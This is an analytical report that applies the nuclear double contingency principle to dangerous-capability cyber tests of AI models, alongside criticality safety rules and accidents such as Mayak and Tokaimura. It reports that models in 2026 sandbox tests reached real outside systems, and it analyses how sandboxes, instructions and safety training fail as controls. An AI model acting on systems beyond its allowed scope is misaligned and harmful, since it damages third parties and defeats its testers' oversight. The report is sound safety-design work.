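# The Double Contingency Principle as a Design Rule for Dangerous Capability Experiments

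## The rule and the experiments it would govern

The double contingency principle is a nuclear safety rule for plants that handle uranium or plutonium outside a reactor, such as fuel factories and reprocessing works. In these plants, too much material in the wrong vessel can start an unintended chain reaction. Designers who follow the rule arrange each process so that no single failure can cause such a reaction. It can start only after at least two unlikely changes with separate causes, and only if the effect of one is still present when the other happens.

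Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have a containment problem. Before releasing a model, they test how well it can do harmful things, such as breaking into computer networks, and they often remove its protections to measure this accurately. In 2026, models in such tests at several organisations reached real systems outside the exercise. The double contingency principle, a rule against accidents with a single cause, is an obvious candidate for preventing this, but it comes from a field with measured physical limits and decades of accident records, and its terms have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

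### A reaction nobody intended

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split other nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Engineers describe this balance with the effective multiplication factor, or k-eff, which is the rate at which a system produces neutrons divided by the rate at which it loses them. When k-eff is below 1, the system is subcritical and every chain of fissions dies out. At exactly 1, it is critical and the reaction sustains itself. Above 1, it is supercritical and the neutron population grows rapidly, usually in a fraction of a second. A criticality accident is an unintended critical or supercritical reaction.

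Criticality accidents harm people through radiation, hardly ever through blast. *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), an Idaho National Laboratory training guide for people who handle fissionable material, records 60 accidents, including some in reactors and laboratory experiments. The accidents killed 21 people, but 48 of the 60 did little or no damage to equipment. Someone within a few feet of a single burst can receive a lethal dose, while someone more than ten or fifteen feet away may suffer only mild sickness. Outside a reactor, the burst usually ends within seconds because the heat boils, melts or scatters the material into a safer arrangement, but this happens too late to protect someone standing beside it.

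That person also gets little warning. There may be no sound, flash, vibration or noticeable heat, and in many cases people cannot sense the reaction even after it has happened. A tank of solution just below critical looks the same as one just above, and a single additional pour can be enough to make it critical. An alarm can detect the radiation, but only once the reaction has begun. Prevention therefore has to control the physical conditions that determine whether k-eff can reach 1.

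Idaho National Laboratory teaches eight of these conditions. The simplest is mass. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal becomes critical at about 46.8 kilograms. If the sphere is surrounded by a foot of water, which bounces escaping neutrons back in, it becomes critical at 22.8 kilograms. This effect is called reflection, and the human body is a good reflector because it is mostly water. Higher enrichment, meaning a larger proportion of uranium-235 in the uranium, also reduces the amount of material a reaction needs.

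Water has a second and larger effect when it mixes with the material. It slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 and plutonium-239 more readily than fast ones. This effect, called moderation, cuts the critical mass of plutonium-239 from about 5.2 kilograms, for a metal sphere in water, to about half a kilogram in a solution at the ideal concentration. Past that point, adding more water makes the system safer again, because water also absorbs neutrons and spreads the material out. This is why a solution of uranium-235 in water cannot go critical below about 12 grams per litre.

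Geometry matters because neutrons escape through the surface. Those 5.2 kilograms of plutonium, critical as a sphere in water, are far from critical as a rod two inches thick, because so many neutrons leak out of the sides. A rod of the same thickness but twice as long, containing about 10 kilograms, is critical again. Absorbers such as boron and cadmium remove neutrons, though cadmium does this well only for slow neutrons and may need a moderator beside it to work at all. Spacing matters because neutrons that leave one container can enter the next, so several containers that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

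The safe limit for each condition depends on the others. A mass limit calculated for dry metal no longer holds once water gets in, and a tank that is safe because it is narrow stops being safe if it bulges. Plants use controls to keep each condition within its limit. An engineered control is part of the equipment, like the narrow tank. An administrative control depends on people following instructions, like a written limit on batch size.

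### The wording and its force

The rule appears in ANSI/ANS-8.1, the American national standard for work with fissionable material outside reactors, published by the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The current edition dates from 2014 and was reaffirmed in 2023. Under Section 4.2.2, which is a single sentence, process designs should have enough margin to require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions" before an accident can happen.

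The "should" is deliberate. Replying to an inquiry about a related standard, ANS (2026) described the principle as recommended, one of seven technical practices that help a plant satisfy section 4.1.2. That section is mandatory and requires the plant to determine, before an operation begins or changes, that the whole process will stay subcritical in normal operation and in every credible abnormal condition. A plant that can show this another way meets the standard without the double contingency principle.

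The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants in the United States, gives the fullest definitions of the terms in its interim staff guidance, *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005). A change is unlikely if it should occur rarely or never in the life of the plant. Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more probable. They are concurrent if the effect of the first lasts until the second occurs, even if they happen at different times.

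Suppose a workstation handles uranium-235 in solution, with a limit of 0.35 kilograms. The smallest amount that can go critical in water is about 0.80 kilograms. If an operator loads the station twice by mistake, it holds 0.70 kilograms and stays subcritical. A third load brings it to 1.05 kilograms, and an accident becomes possible. Two errors therefore separate normal work from danger, but a designer can get this arithmetic right and still have little real protection. If one operator makes both errors because of one misread label, they share a cause and count as a single contingency. If double loading happens every few months, it is not the unlikely event that the rule requires. If a colleague finds the surplus batch and removes it before the next one arrives, the errors are no longer concurrent and the margin is restored.

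US law makes the recommendation mandatory for some plants. 10 CFR 70.64(a)(9) requires a design to provide for criticality control "including adherence to the double contingency principle". This applies to new facilities and to new processes at existing ones, and many older plants accepted the same duty in their licences. The regulation allows an exception where a plant's own safety analysis shows that the criterion is unnecessary. NRC staff also accepted that strict adherence may sometimes be impracticable, but they expected such cases to be exceedingly rare and wanted a convincing demonstration each time.

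A nearly identical rule governs the storage of spent reactor fuel. NRC's *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety*, section 72.124 of the same title, uses the verb "must" and describes the two changes as "concurrent or sequential", so they need not happen at the same time. Either section may change. In June 2026 NRC (2026) proposed sweeping changes to its licensing rules for the fuel cycle, and Power Magazine listed Parts 70 and 72, which contain these two sections, among those the proposal would amend.

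The Department of Energy (DOE) authorises and oversees nuclear facilities outside NRC's licensing system, including those of the national laboratories. The current order, DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026), took effect in August and requires contractors to explain how they will satisfy the requirements of the ANSI/ANS-8 family of standards. They must also show that entire processes remain subcritical in normal and credible abnormal conditions. The order's chapter on criticality does not name the double contingency principle, and neither does DOE's *Facility Safety* (2025), a parallel order for facilities under the department's Office of Nuclear Energy. DOE lists the ANSI/ANS-8 standards as required methods under an earlier order too. But a duty to satisfy a standard's requirements does not clearly extend to a recommendation in it. On the current text, DOE requires subcriticality, and the principle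 is a recommended way to achieve it. Contractors whose agreements incorporate older terms remain bound by those terms until the contract changes.

The rule is older than the regulations that now refer to it. NRC staff said in 2005 that their regulation was fairly new but the thinking behind it was older, since plants had historically committed to ANSI/ANS-8.1. American engineers had a Nuclear Safety Guide from 1957, and national standards followed in the 1960s. This report leaves open which of these documents first contained the two-change wording.

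Engineers needed such a rule for plants where people work beside the material, because their safety depends on the reaction never starting. In the foreword to *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, by McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), Hugh Paxton recalled the early critical experiments at Los Alamos, in which physicists deliberately brought assemblies close to criticality. They lost control of several, but the operators were a quarter of a mile away and nobody was harmed. Paxton called an accident in a Los Alamos process plant "another matter", because there the protection was supposed to come from safety practices and not from distance or shielding.

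### Testing a model with its safeguards off

A dangerous capability experiment measures how well an AI model can do something harmful. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes this from whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Capability is what a particular person could accomplish with the model, or in some cases what the model could accomplish on its own, so even a perfectly obedient model can score high.

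The relevant experiments involve offensive cyber tasks, commonly capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains the set-up. Testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. The machines form a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching other systems. Most of these tests are supposed to have no internet connection, and the testers tell the model so.

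The practice has grown quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. By 2026 it was also using benchmarks that test whether a model can discover previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outside firms build and help run some of the environments, so the people operating a test may work for two organisations and have different assumptions about how the network is configured.

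Developers train the public versions of these models to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs called classifiers to detect and block misuse, and monitor what users do. Testers remove some of these protections because they interfere with the measurement. If a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Anthropic gives this reason, and adds that it needs this information to design suitable safeguards for release.

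*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) raises the further concern that evaluators will miss abilities that malicious actors later find. An attacker may have months to work around a model's refusals, and evaluators have little advantage over someone who steals or downloads its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. One remedy is to give evaluators an advantage over attackers, such as access to a model without safety training or permission to train one specifically for the dangerous task. According to the paper, this kind of access calls for robust security around the model.

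"Safeguards off" can thus describe different kinds of models. In the lightest configuration, testers switch off the public product's classifiers and monitoring but leave the model's safety training in place. Anthropic's models were in this state in the runs that reached real companies. Testers can also use further training or changed instructions to make the model refuse fewer offensive tasks, while keeping the rest of its training in place. The phrase "reduced refusals" does not specify how much restraint remains, which depends on the method. A "helpful-only" model has no safety training at all. Anthropic sometimes uses such models in testing, but it did not use them in those runs.

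The differences matter when counting controls. A classifier is a separate program that can block an action however the model interprets its situation, so it resembles an engineered control. Safety training is closer to an administrative control because it depends on the model recognising that an action is out of bounds. Without the classifiers, that recognition may be all that prevents a sandbox fault from harming a real victim, and a helpful-only model may lack even that. Switching off the monitoring also removes one way of noticing that something has gone wrong.

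Anthropic holds that it must test without the usual safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. It also states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found, and that testing without them is safe only if the containment is adequate. An accurate measurement therefore requires removing a working control. That seems a good reason to be strict about the controls that remain, and the double contingency principle provides that strictness.

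### Plant and test side by side

Nobody appears to have published an application of the double contingency principle to AI testing, and the comparison made here has no standing in either field. The nearest idea already in use is defence in depth, which Anthropic invokes in discussing its incidents. It means having several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. In nuclear regulation, Section 70.64 requires defence in depth and double contingency as separate duties, and only double contingency specifies how many changes must precede an accident and how they must relate to each other. Three layers that fail together can look like defence in depth in a diagram, but they would not satisfy the double contingency principle.

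| | Plant handling fissionable material | Offensive cyber test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Criticality accident | Out-of-scope action: the model acts on a real system or person outside the test |
| Process condition | Mass, geometry, concentration, moderation, absorbers, spacing | Network routes out of the sandbox, credentials and tools within the model's reach, targets named in the task |
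| Control | Narrow tank (engineered); written batch limit (administrative) | Blocked network connection (engineered); instruction to stay in scope (administrative) |
| Operator | Worker who moves and processes the material | Staff who configure and run the test; in part, the model |

The row for the accident hides the fact that a fuel plant must avoid a chain reaction of any size, while an offensive test is meant to produce a good attack on the fictional target. An out-of-scope action is an accident because the attack lands somewhere other than that target. The test is therefore less like Paxton's process plant than like the experiments with the operators a quarter of a mile away, where the dangerous state was the object of study and separation kept it harmless. After 2026, it is very doubtful that a sandbox deserves the trust that physicists placed in that distance.

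The operator's row is the most awkward because the model is the hazard but is also treated much like an operator. When testers tell a model which systems are in scope, they rely on it to follow instructions, much as a fuel plant relies on a trained worker to follow the batch limit. In the plant, the worker and the uranium are separate, but a control that works by instructing the model depends on the system whose behaviour is in doubt.

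Idaho National Laboratory reports that none of the criticality accidents on record involved unpredictable or inexplicable physics; the conditions that caused them were known to be unsafe, and safe ones had usually been written down beforehand. A plant's engineers can say that 0.70 kilograms is below the line and 1.05 kilograms is above it. Testers have no equivalent of k-eff for a model, so they have to set limits before they can state how much access, skill and time add up to a breakout. Anthropic points out that testing takes place before release precisely because nobody knows what the model is capable of.

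## Changes in process conditions: what has to be counted

Plants set their limits in a criticality safety evaluation, a written analysis in which an engineer shows that a process meets the subcriticality requirement in section 4.1.2 of ANSI/ANS-8.1. For double contingency, the engineer must also trace every path to an accident and count the changes in process conditions along it. That count often differs from the number of safety measures in the plant.

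### From normal operation to a list of paths

Under DOE's *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations* (2007), the engineer first estimates how far each relevant quantity moves during normal work, allowing generously for its usual variations, and shows that the process is subcritical across the whole range. NRC counts a condition as normal if it can arise while every item the plant relies on for safety is working.

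The engineer next searches for abnormal conditions. DOE wants the engineer to watch the process in person if it already exists, and to look through drawings, flow sheets and the facility's general safety analysis for events such as a sprinkler going off, a glovebox rupturing or a storage rack collapsing. NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (2020), a procedure for the agency's inspectors, adds earthquakes, storms, floods, fires, spills and maintenance work. It also names several systematic methods, including fault trees, which start from the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and event trees, which start from one failure and work forwards. Inspectors check how thorough this search was because, in NRC's experience, failure to anticipate or evaluate a credible condition has been a recurring factor in accidents.

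An abnormal condition needs analysis only if it is credible, but ANSI/ANS-8.1 does not define "credible". ANS leaves the judgement to the criticality safety staff, operations supervisors and other professionals involved, and accepts that their answers may differ between processes and sites. In 2005 NRC listed three grounds for dismissing an event as not credible. An external event is not credible if its frequency, conservatively estimated, is less than once in a million years. A process deviation is not credible if it would require many unlikely human actions that nobody has a reason or motive to perform, or if physical law makes it impossible or unquestionably extremely unlikely.

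Of the remaining events, the engineer must consider single failures, chains of related failures, and chains of independent deviations that are not individually unlikely. The analysis excludes simultaneous independent failures of several safety items. NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications* (2015) explains that the search for credible abnormal conditions need not go further than double contingency requires.

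The engineer then shows that k-eff stays below 1 in each condition, with room to spare. For simple cases, limits from a standard or a handbook are enough. If a computer code calculates k-eff, the engineer first runs it on experiments that were exactly critical, so that their true k-eff was about 1. The average difference between the calculated and true values is the code's bias. The highest result that the plant may accept is called the upper subcritical limit:

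upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − minimum margin

Suppose the code gives 0.995 on average for those experiments, a bias of −0.005. With an uncertainty of 0.010 and a minimum margin of 0.020, the limit is 1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.020 = 0.965. A calculated k-eff of 0.97 fails, even though it is below 1. NRC staff should not accept a margin smaller than 0.02 even under the best conditions, because the underlying nuclear data are uncertain by 1 or 2 per cent and past errors in the codes have shifted k-eff by about as much.

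If the plant does not control a quantity, the engineer has to assume its worst credible value. For example, if nothing limits the water in a vessel, the engineer assumes the credible amount that makes a reaction easiest.

A system with a low k-eff can still be only one change away from an accident. NRC's example is a storage vessel of uranium dioxide powder, which is far below critical when dry but may become critical if water is added. By contrast, natural uranium in ordinary water can have a k-eff close to 1 but will never exceed it. The engineer therefore has to trace the paths to an accident as well as calculate k-eff. Double contingency holds only if every credible path contains at least two changes that qualify.

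### Why the rule counts changes

DOE defines a process condition as the state of an operation, usually described by the values of physical parameters such as mass, density and geometry. A contingency is an unlikely change in such a condition. The rule counts changes because they bring the material closer to a reaction. Controls make those changes unlikely, and the number of controls needed depends on the process.

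NRC accepts a narrow vessel as the only control if the vessel is so robust that it will unquestionably not leak, corrosion is not credible, and the material cannot credibly collect in an unsafe shape. NRC then treats the principle as met by definition, because no credible path to an accident remains.

A narrow column that could credibly leak needs another control. In the NRC's example, the column stands over a dike, a containment basin shaped to keep spilled solution subcritical. An accident on this path requires both a leak and a failure of the dike. Staff must also either be present to notice a leak or inspect the equipment periodically. A whole process generally needs more than two controls, because there are many paths to an accident and a control on one path may not prevent an accident on another.

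Sometimes a plant needs no explicit control on a process condition because nature or circumstance already limits it. The NRC mentions powder, which cannot exceed its theoretical maximum density, and a plant with no means of enriching uranium beyond 5 per cent. More debatably, it allows a plant to rely on a low historical likelihood of flooding.

The count can also be lower than a list of equipment would suggest. NRC counts a single control that limits two parameters as only one component of double contingency. If one valve keeps both water and extra uranium out of a vessel, its failure lets in both. DOE similarly warns against relying on simple formulas to show that an accident is not credible, such as treating three concurrent contingencies or the failure of four controls as proof.

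NRC and DOE have differed over whether both changes may involve the same parameter. NRC prefers control of two parameters but accepts one if at least two independent failures would have to occur for an accident to happen. DOE's 2007 guidelines interpret ANSI/ANS-8.1 as intending control of two independent parameters. Under those guidelines, a process with a credible accident and only one controlled parameter does not meet the principle, though DOE could still approve it. DOE issued a later edition in 2017 and has since proposed reaffirming it, having found no essential updates.

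NRC's position has been more stable. In 2015 the agency copied its 2005 interim guidance almost word for word into an appendix of the *Standard Review Plan*. The appendix adds examples of operations that may rely on a single contingency, such as storage yards for uranium hexafluoride cylinders, where the intact cylinder is the only barrier against water. NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 would relax several requirements for fuel plants, but according to the accompanying explanation, section 70.64, which contains the double contingency requirement, continues to apply to new facilities and new processes.

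### Which controls come first

The NRC ranks controls in four classes. Passive engineered controls, such as a narrow tank, come first because they work without moving parts or human action. Active engineered controls, such as a detector that closes a valve, come second because they must sense a problem and respond to it. Enhanced administrative controls, in which a person acts with help from a device, come third. For example, an operator may follow a written batch limit while a computer tracks each transfer and sounds an alarm if the total is too high. Simple administrative controls, which depend on a person following an instruction unaided, come last.

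The NRC also ranks controlled parameters by preference. It prefers geometry wherever practicable and regards fixed neutron absorbers as among the best methods. Reflection, concentration and dissolved absorbers are among the least preferred.

NRC prefers two controls on different parameters to two on the same one, because a shared failure is hard to rule out when both depend on a single quantity. One example NRC accepts is a calciner, a furnace that heats uranium material. Its interior is only high enough for one layer of pellet trays, which limits the geometry. Temperature sensors sound an alarm if the furnace becomes too cool, which limits moderation. If a plant has to rely on one parameter, NRC prefers two different kinds of control to two copies of the same kind.

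Applicants may depart from this order of preference, but NRC expects them to follow it in most cases and to justify exceptions. A long list of written instructions may still satisfy double contingency, but the applicant has more to prove.

### Moving solution out of a safe vessel

Suppose a plant must move uranium solution from a narrow vessel, whose shape keeps the solution subcritical, into a wide tank. The tank lacks that protection, so safety now depends on keeping the solution dilute enough, and concentration is one of the least preferred parameters to rely on. NRC inspectors are particularly concerned about these transfers, including unintended ones caused by backflow or spills.

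In the arrangement the NRC accepts, two operators draw separate samples. A laboratory analyses them by two methods, and both results must be within the concentration limit before anyone may authorise the transfer. The area supervisor keeps the key to the transfer pump so nobody can skip the procedure by accident. A radiation detector on the pipe also monitors the solution and automatically closes a valve if the concentration is too high.

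NRC classifies these five or six safety measures as one administrative control with a high degree of redundancy and one engineered control. A batch that is too concentrated can start moving only if both samples wrongly pass or somebody gets around the locked pump. It must then get past the detector and the valve. The samples, the laboratory methods and the key all make the first failure less likely, and the detector and valve supply the second barrier.

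Without the detector and valve, the arrangement does not satisfy double contingency. Two operators still draw two samples, but NRC does not generally accept two samples as both halves of double contingency, because it is difficult to ensure that they are completely independent. If the vessel is poorly mixed, for instance, both operators may draw from the same dilute layer. NRC also rejects an arrangement in which a single departure from procedure could cause an unauthorised transfer. A single sample is too weak to serve even as one half of double contingency, because somebody must draw, label, analyse, record and read it correctly, and a mistake at any step can defeat it.

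The *Standard Review Plan* is not entirely consistent on this point. Its criteria for controlling concentration allow a plant to authorise such a transfer on the basis of "dual independent sampling and/or in-line monitoring", provided that no single error can send concentrated solution to the wide tank. An applicant could read this as permission to rely on two samples alone. The word "generally" in the worked example leaves some room for that reading, but the applicant would have to show the independence that NRC considers so difficult to achieve. Under DOE's 2007 guidelines, even the arrangement with the detector would fall short, because every control in it acts on concentration.

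The accepted arrangement also protects only the path through the monitored pipe. Once the solution is in the wide tank, somebody could add a chemical that makes the uranium precipitate and collect as a solid. The samples and the detector cannot guard against this, so NRC wants the tank closed and locked. A leak into the tank through another pipe would also bypass the detector. Changes in process conditions have to be counted separately for each of these paths.

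### Conditions that nobody controls

In *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements*, a set of slides for the NRC, Tripp sorts the arrangements that fail into eight groups. The last is "reliance on undeclared controls", where safety depends on a condition that the plant never committed to maintaining.

The NRC gives the example of a powder-blending operation in which the engineer assumes that the uranium oxide is less dense than its theoretical maximum. This is probably true on an ordinary day, but density depends on the furnace temperature and the pressure of the pellet press, and nobody controls these for criticality safety or samples the powder to confirm the result. A change of supplier or furnace setting could therefore change the usual density without breaking any rule. Assuming the theoretical maximum would have been acceptable, because the powder cannot exceed it.

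A storage vault may be safe only because its current inventory is small, with no procedure or licence limit to keep it small. Safety may also depend on the dimensions of a vessel. If nobody has identified those dimensions as a criticality control, a maintenance team could replace the vessel with a wider one without realising the danger.

Other arrangements fail because nobody can tell whether the control worked. NRC does not accept an operator's judgment that a solution has changed colour, or that a tank is "essentially empty". Some tasks are too complicated to trust, such as calculating the mass of all the plastic and paper in a glovebox. Engineered controls can also fail the test, since pressure may make a narrow vessel bulge, and heat or corrosive gas may degrade an instrument. One rejected example relies on a pump breaking down before a dangerous amount of uranium collects in its oil,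 although nobody has ever observed such a breakdown.

The margin around a control can matter more than the control itself. NRC describes two storage areas where the same written rule keeps containers at least 24 inches apart. NRC accepts the first, where an accident would require someone to gather a very large number of containers into a spherical heap and surround it closely with water. It rejects the second, where a few containers 23 inches apart would be enough to cause an accident.

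Legally, these rejections mean only that the arrangements are too weak to demonstrate, through double contingency, that a process meets NRC's subcriticality requirement. According to Tripp, NRC did not redefine double contingency, and protection that was acceptable before remained acceptable. A plant with a weaker arrangement can therefore keep it, but must use another method to show that the process stays subcritical.

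### Counting changes in an offensive test

The same steps can be applied to an offensive cyber test, where the accident is an out-of-scope action. No standard lists the parameters that determine whether this can happen, but Anthropic's published set-up suggests at least four.

| Parameter | What it describes | Normal condition | Possible abnormal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Systems to which the model can connect | Only the machines in the exercise | An internet connection is open that testers believe is closed |
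| Model safeguards | Training, classifiers and monitoring in force | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training in place | Altered instructions weaken the model's restraint more than testers intended |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and accounts the model can use | Only those invented for the exercise | A working credential for a real system is within reach |
| Run time | Length of a run and number of attempts | A planned limit | The run continues after the limit |

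The parameters depend on each other, as they do in a plant. A credential is harmless if the model cannot connect to the system that the credential opens. A longer run gives the model more time to find an existing connection, but doesn't create one.

In such a test, the model tries to break into something because that is its task, and the testers have deliberately removed its classifiers. These conditions are severe, but they are part of normal operation, so neither counts as a contingency. NRC's ground for dismissing improbable sequences of actions, that there is no "reason or motive" for them, is also hard to use here, because the task gives the model a reason to try whatever seems to lead to the flag.

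Testers cannot calculate k-eff for each abnormal condition, but they can check whether the model could reach a real system after that one change. If it could, and no remaining control would reliably stop it, the rule for uncontrolled parameters suggests making the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it will act.

Suppose a test plan lists six safety measures. The sandbox has no internet connection, and a contract requires the outside firm that builds it to keep it offline. The testers tell the model that it has no internet access and instruct it to attack only the fictional target. The model has had safety training. Staff review the logs after each run.

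Suppose the internet connection is open by mistake. The sandbox and the contract were both meant to keep it closed, so both have failed. The statement to the model is false. The instruction to attack only the fictional target still applies, but the model may treat any machine it finds as part of the exercise. The log review comes too late to prevent an action during the run. After this one change, five of the six measures offer little or no protection.

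The remaining measure is safety training, and whether it counts as a second contingency is open to argument. It may well stop some attacks, but Anthropic's models had their safety training in the runs that reached real companies, so a test plan cannot assume that it will hold. The false statement about internet access also makes it harder for the model to recognise a real system. In NRC's terms, safety training resembles the pump that is presumed to break down in time, because its behaviour under adverse conditions is uncertain. NRC allows a fairly common failure to form part of a contingency if the combination is unlikely. On that basis, safety training could strengthen another control, but testers would need evidence before counting it as a contingency by itself. Without that evidence, the six measures provide one contingency on this path.

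A record of uneventful runs does not add a second required change. As long as the connection stays closed, the model may never come close to a real system, just as dry uranium powder stays far below critical. The record is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the connection opened.

The changes in process conditions have to be counted separately for other paths. Some tests may allow a connection to one outside service because the exercise needs it. If the model can reach a working credential for that service, it could act on a real account without any failure of the network controls. Checking again that the rest of the internet is closed would not block this path, just as sampling a solution before its transfer does not detect a chemical added to the tank afterwards.

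## What the record of criticality accidents supports

Accidents reveal more than uneventful years about how a plant's controls would behave under strain, and the nuclear industry has documented enough of them to check the double contingency principle against experience. McLaughlin and colleagues divided the 60 known criticality accidents into two groups. Thirty-eight happened in critical experiments and research reactors, where people meant to bring material close to criticality. The other 22 bear directly on the principle because they happened in process plants, where nobody intended to approach criticality. ANS (2026) counts 13 of these in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan.

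### Twenty-two accidents in process plants

The 22 accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. Twenty-one involved solutions or slurries, and one, at the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978, involved plutonium metal ingots. None involved powder, and none happened in storage or transport.

This pattern makes physical sense. Water reduces the amount of material a reaction needs, and, as the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) points out, liquids leak, flow and migrate into places with an unfavourable shape. But nobody has published how much work the plants did with liquids and how much with powders, so the pattern does not show the relative risk of the two.

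McLaughlin and colleagues found that no accident resulted from a single failure. Equipment faults played a minor part or none, and a criticality analyst's faulty calculation caused none of the accidents. Human error was the dominant cause every time. Supervisors, senior managers and regulators also bore some responsibility in every case.

The first accident on their list, at the Soviet plutonium plant Mayak in March 1953, shows how such causes combined. The plant limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required staff to keep certain vessels empty to space out the full ones, but staff were ignoring both rules. Two vessels that should have been empty held about 620 grams between them, and the day's plan was to move all of it into a third, which was logged as empty. That transfer alone would have exceeded the mass limit. The third vessel already contained another 224 grams, and the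 combined solution went critical.

The operators had no training in criticality safety, and the building had no criticality alarm. When the solution foamed and grew hot, they pumped it back where it came from. The reaction did not restart, because the first burst had thrown some of the solution into a vacuum trap. Mayak had lost the protection of its mass limit and its empty vessels well before that shift, so safety depended on the log, which was wrong.

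### The fall in the accident rate

Plants reported no process accidents in the first decade of work with significant quantities of fissile material, when operations were small. Around 1960 there was about one a year in Russia and about one a year in the United States. McLaughlin and colleagues put the later rate at about one in ten years. The dates in their review give these totals:

| Period | Russia | United States | Britain and Japan |
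|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

One in ten years fits Russia after 1965. Worldwide there were six accidents in those 34 years, or one every five to six years.

No process accident is known since 1999. If accidents had continued at random at the worldwide rate of 1966 to 1999, the chance of a gap this long would be about 1 per cent, so the risk has probably fallen again. That calculation assumes that accidents become public, which has not always been true. The 1989 edition of the Los Alamos review described only eight of the twenty process accidents that had happened by then. The other twelve were all Russian.

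McLaughlin and colleagues offer several reasons for the fall in accidents in the 1960s. Plants replaced vessels of unsafe shape. In Russia, nearly all process vessels had unsafe shapes before the country's first accident, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. Managers paid more attention to the hazard and appointed specialists to deal with it. Engineers also compiled data on critical masses and wrote the first national standards. For the later period, the NCSD Education Committee adds more rigorous hazard assessment, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons between plants.

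These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. Production pressure may also have eased, since most of the accidents date from the peak years of the Cold War. An annual accident rate also doesn't adjust for how much material the plants processed. McLaughlin and colleagues do not single out the double contingency principle. It may have helped through the standards they credit, but the fall in accidents is equally good evidence that narrow vessels helped.

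### Seven batches at Tokaimura

The most recent of the 22 accidents happened on 30 September 1999 in Tokaimura, about 120 kilometres north-east of Tokyo. JCO, a fuel company there, usually handled uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, but it had an order for uranium solution enriched to 18.8 per cent for an experimental reactor, Joyo. The limit at that enrichment was 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch, so the order of about 16.8 kilograms came to seven batches.

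Under the licensed procedure, workers were to dissolve each batch in a dedicated vessel and transfer the solution to narrow columns, whose shape kept it subcritical. They were to mix it there with bubbled nitrogen, then drain it into bottles for shipment.

JCO departed from this procedure in stages. First, workers began dissolving the powder in 10-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour. Clefs CEA's *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in a French nuclear research journal, dates this change to 1993 and its extension to 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) gives November 1996. Whichever date is right, JCO made the change without its regulator's permission. But workers still used the narrow columns, so the process kept its main protection.

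The columns were awkward to empty because the drain was only about 10 centimetres above the floor. In September 1999 the crew instead used a precipitation tank, which had a mechanical stirrer and made the bottles much easier to fill. The tank was 45 centimetres across and held about 100 litres. Even JCO's unlicensed procedure did not include this step.

Three workers prepared four batches on 29 September and poured them into the tank through a funnel. They added two more the next morning. Radiation alarms sounded at about 10:35, when they had nearly finished pouring the seventh. The tank then held about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, roughly seven times the limit. The worker holding the funnel died 82 days later, and the one pouring died after 210 days. The third, who was at a desk a few metres away, survived.

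After the first burst, the reaction settled at a lower level and continued for about twenty hours. Cooling water in a jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution, and according to Clefs CEA, this amount of uranium would not have gone critical without the water. Small teams took turns working outside the building to drain the jacket, each staying only briefly because of the radiation. They broke open a pipe and eventually forced the water out with argon gas, which stopped the reaction. Other workers then added boric acid to the tank to keep the solution subcritical. Meanwhile, the authorities had evacuated about 160 people living nearby and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors.

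JCO had ordinary radiation alarms but no criticality alarm. NRC (2000) attributed the missing alarm to the licensing review, which had wrongly ruled out a criticality accident from any malfunction or other failure. For the same reason, Japan's national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover the plant. The regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. After the radiation alarms sounded, people at the site were unsure at first whether a criticality accident had happened, and later whether it was still going on. Workers at a nearby lumber yard were not told to leave until about 3 p.m.

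JCO had laid off about a third of its workforce in the previous year. Two of the three workers had never run this process, and the third had only a few months' experience of it. Their actions are easier to understand because, according to Clefs CEA, they had worked for years with 5 per cent uranium, for which the limit was 16 kilograms, close to the amount they put in the tank.

According to the NRC, management failures meant that the controls required for double contingency were "compromised and lost". On paper there were two controls, the shape of the columns and a mass limit of one batch. The crew removed both with a single decision, to use a tank instead of the columns so that they could mix seven batches together. The tank lacked the columns' protective shape, and mixing seven batches in one vessel necessarily broke the mass limit.

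### Several causes, one contingency

The finding that no accident had a single cause supports the double contingency principle less than it seems to, because the principle concerns changes in process conditions rather than causes in general. At Tokaimura, investigators named the layoffs, the lack of training, the unapproved procedure, the inadequate licensing review and the missing inspections as causes. None of these was a change in process conditions. They made one bad decision more likely, and that decision changed both the shape of the vessel and the mass inside it. Because both changes came from the same decision, they count as one contingency, even though the accident had several causes.

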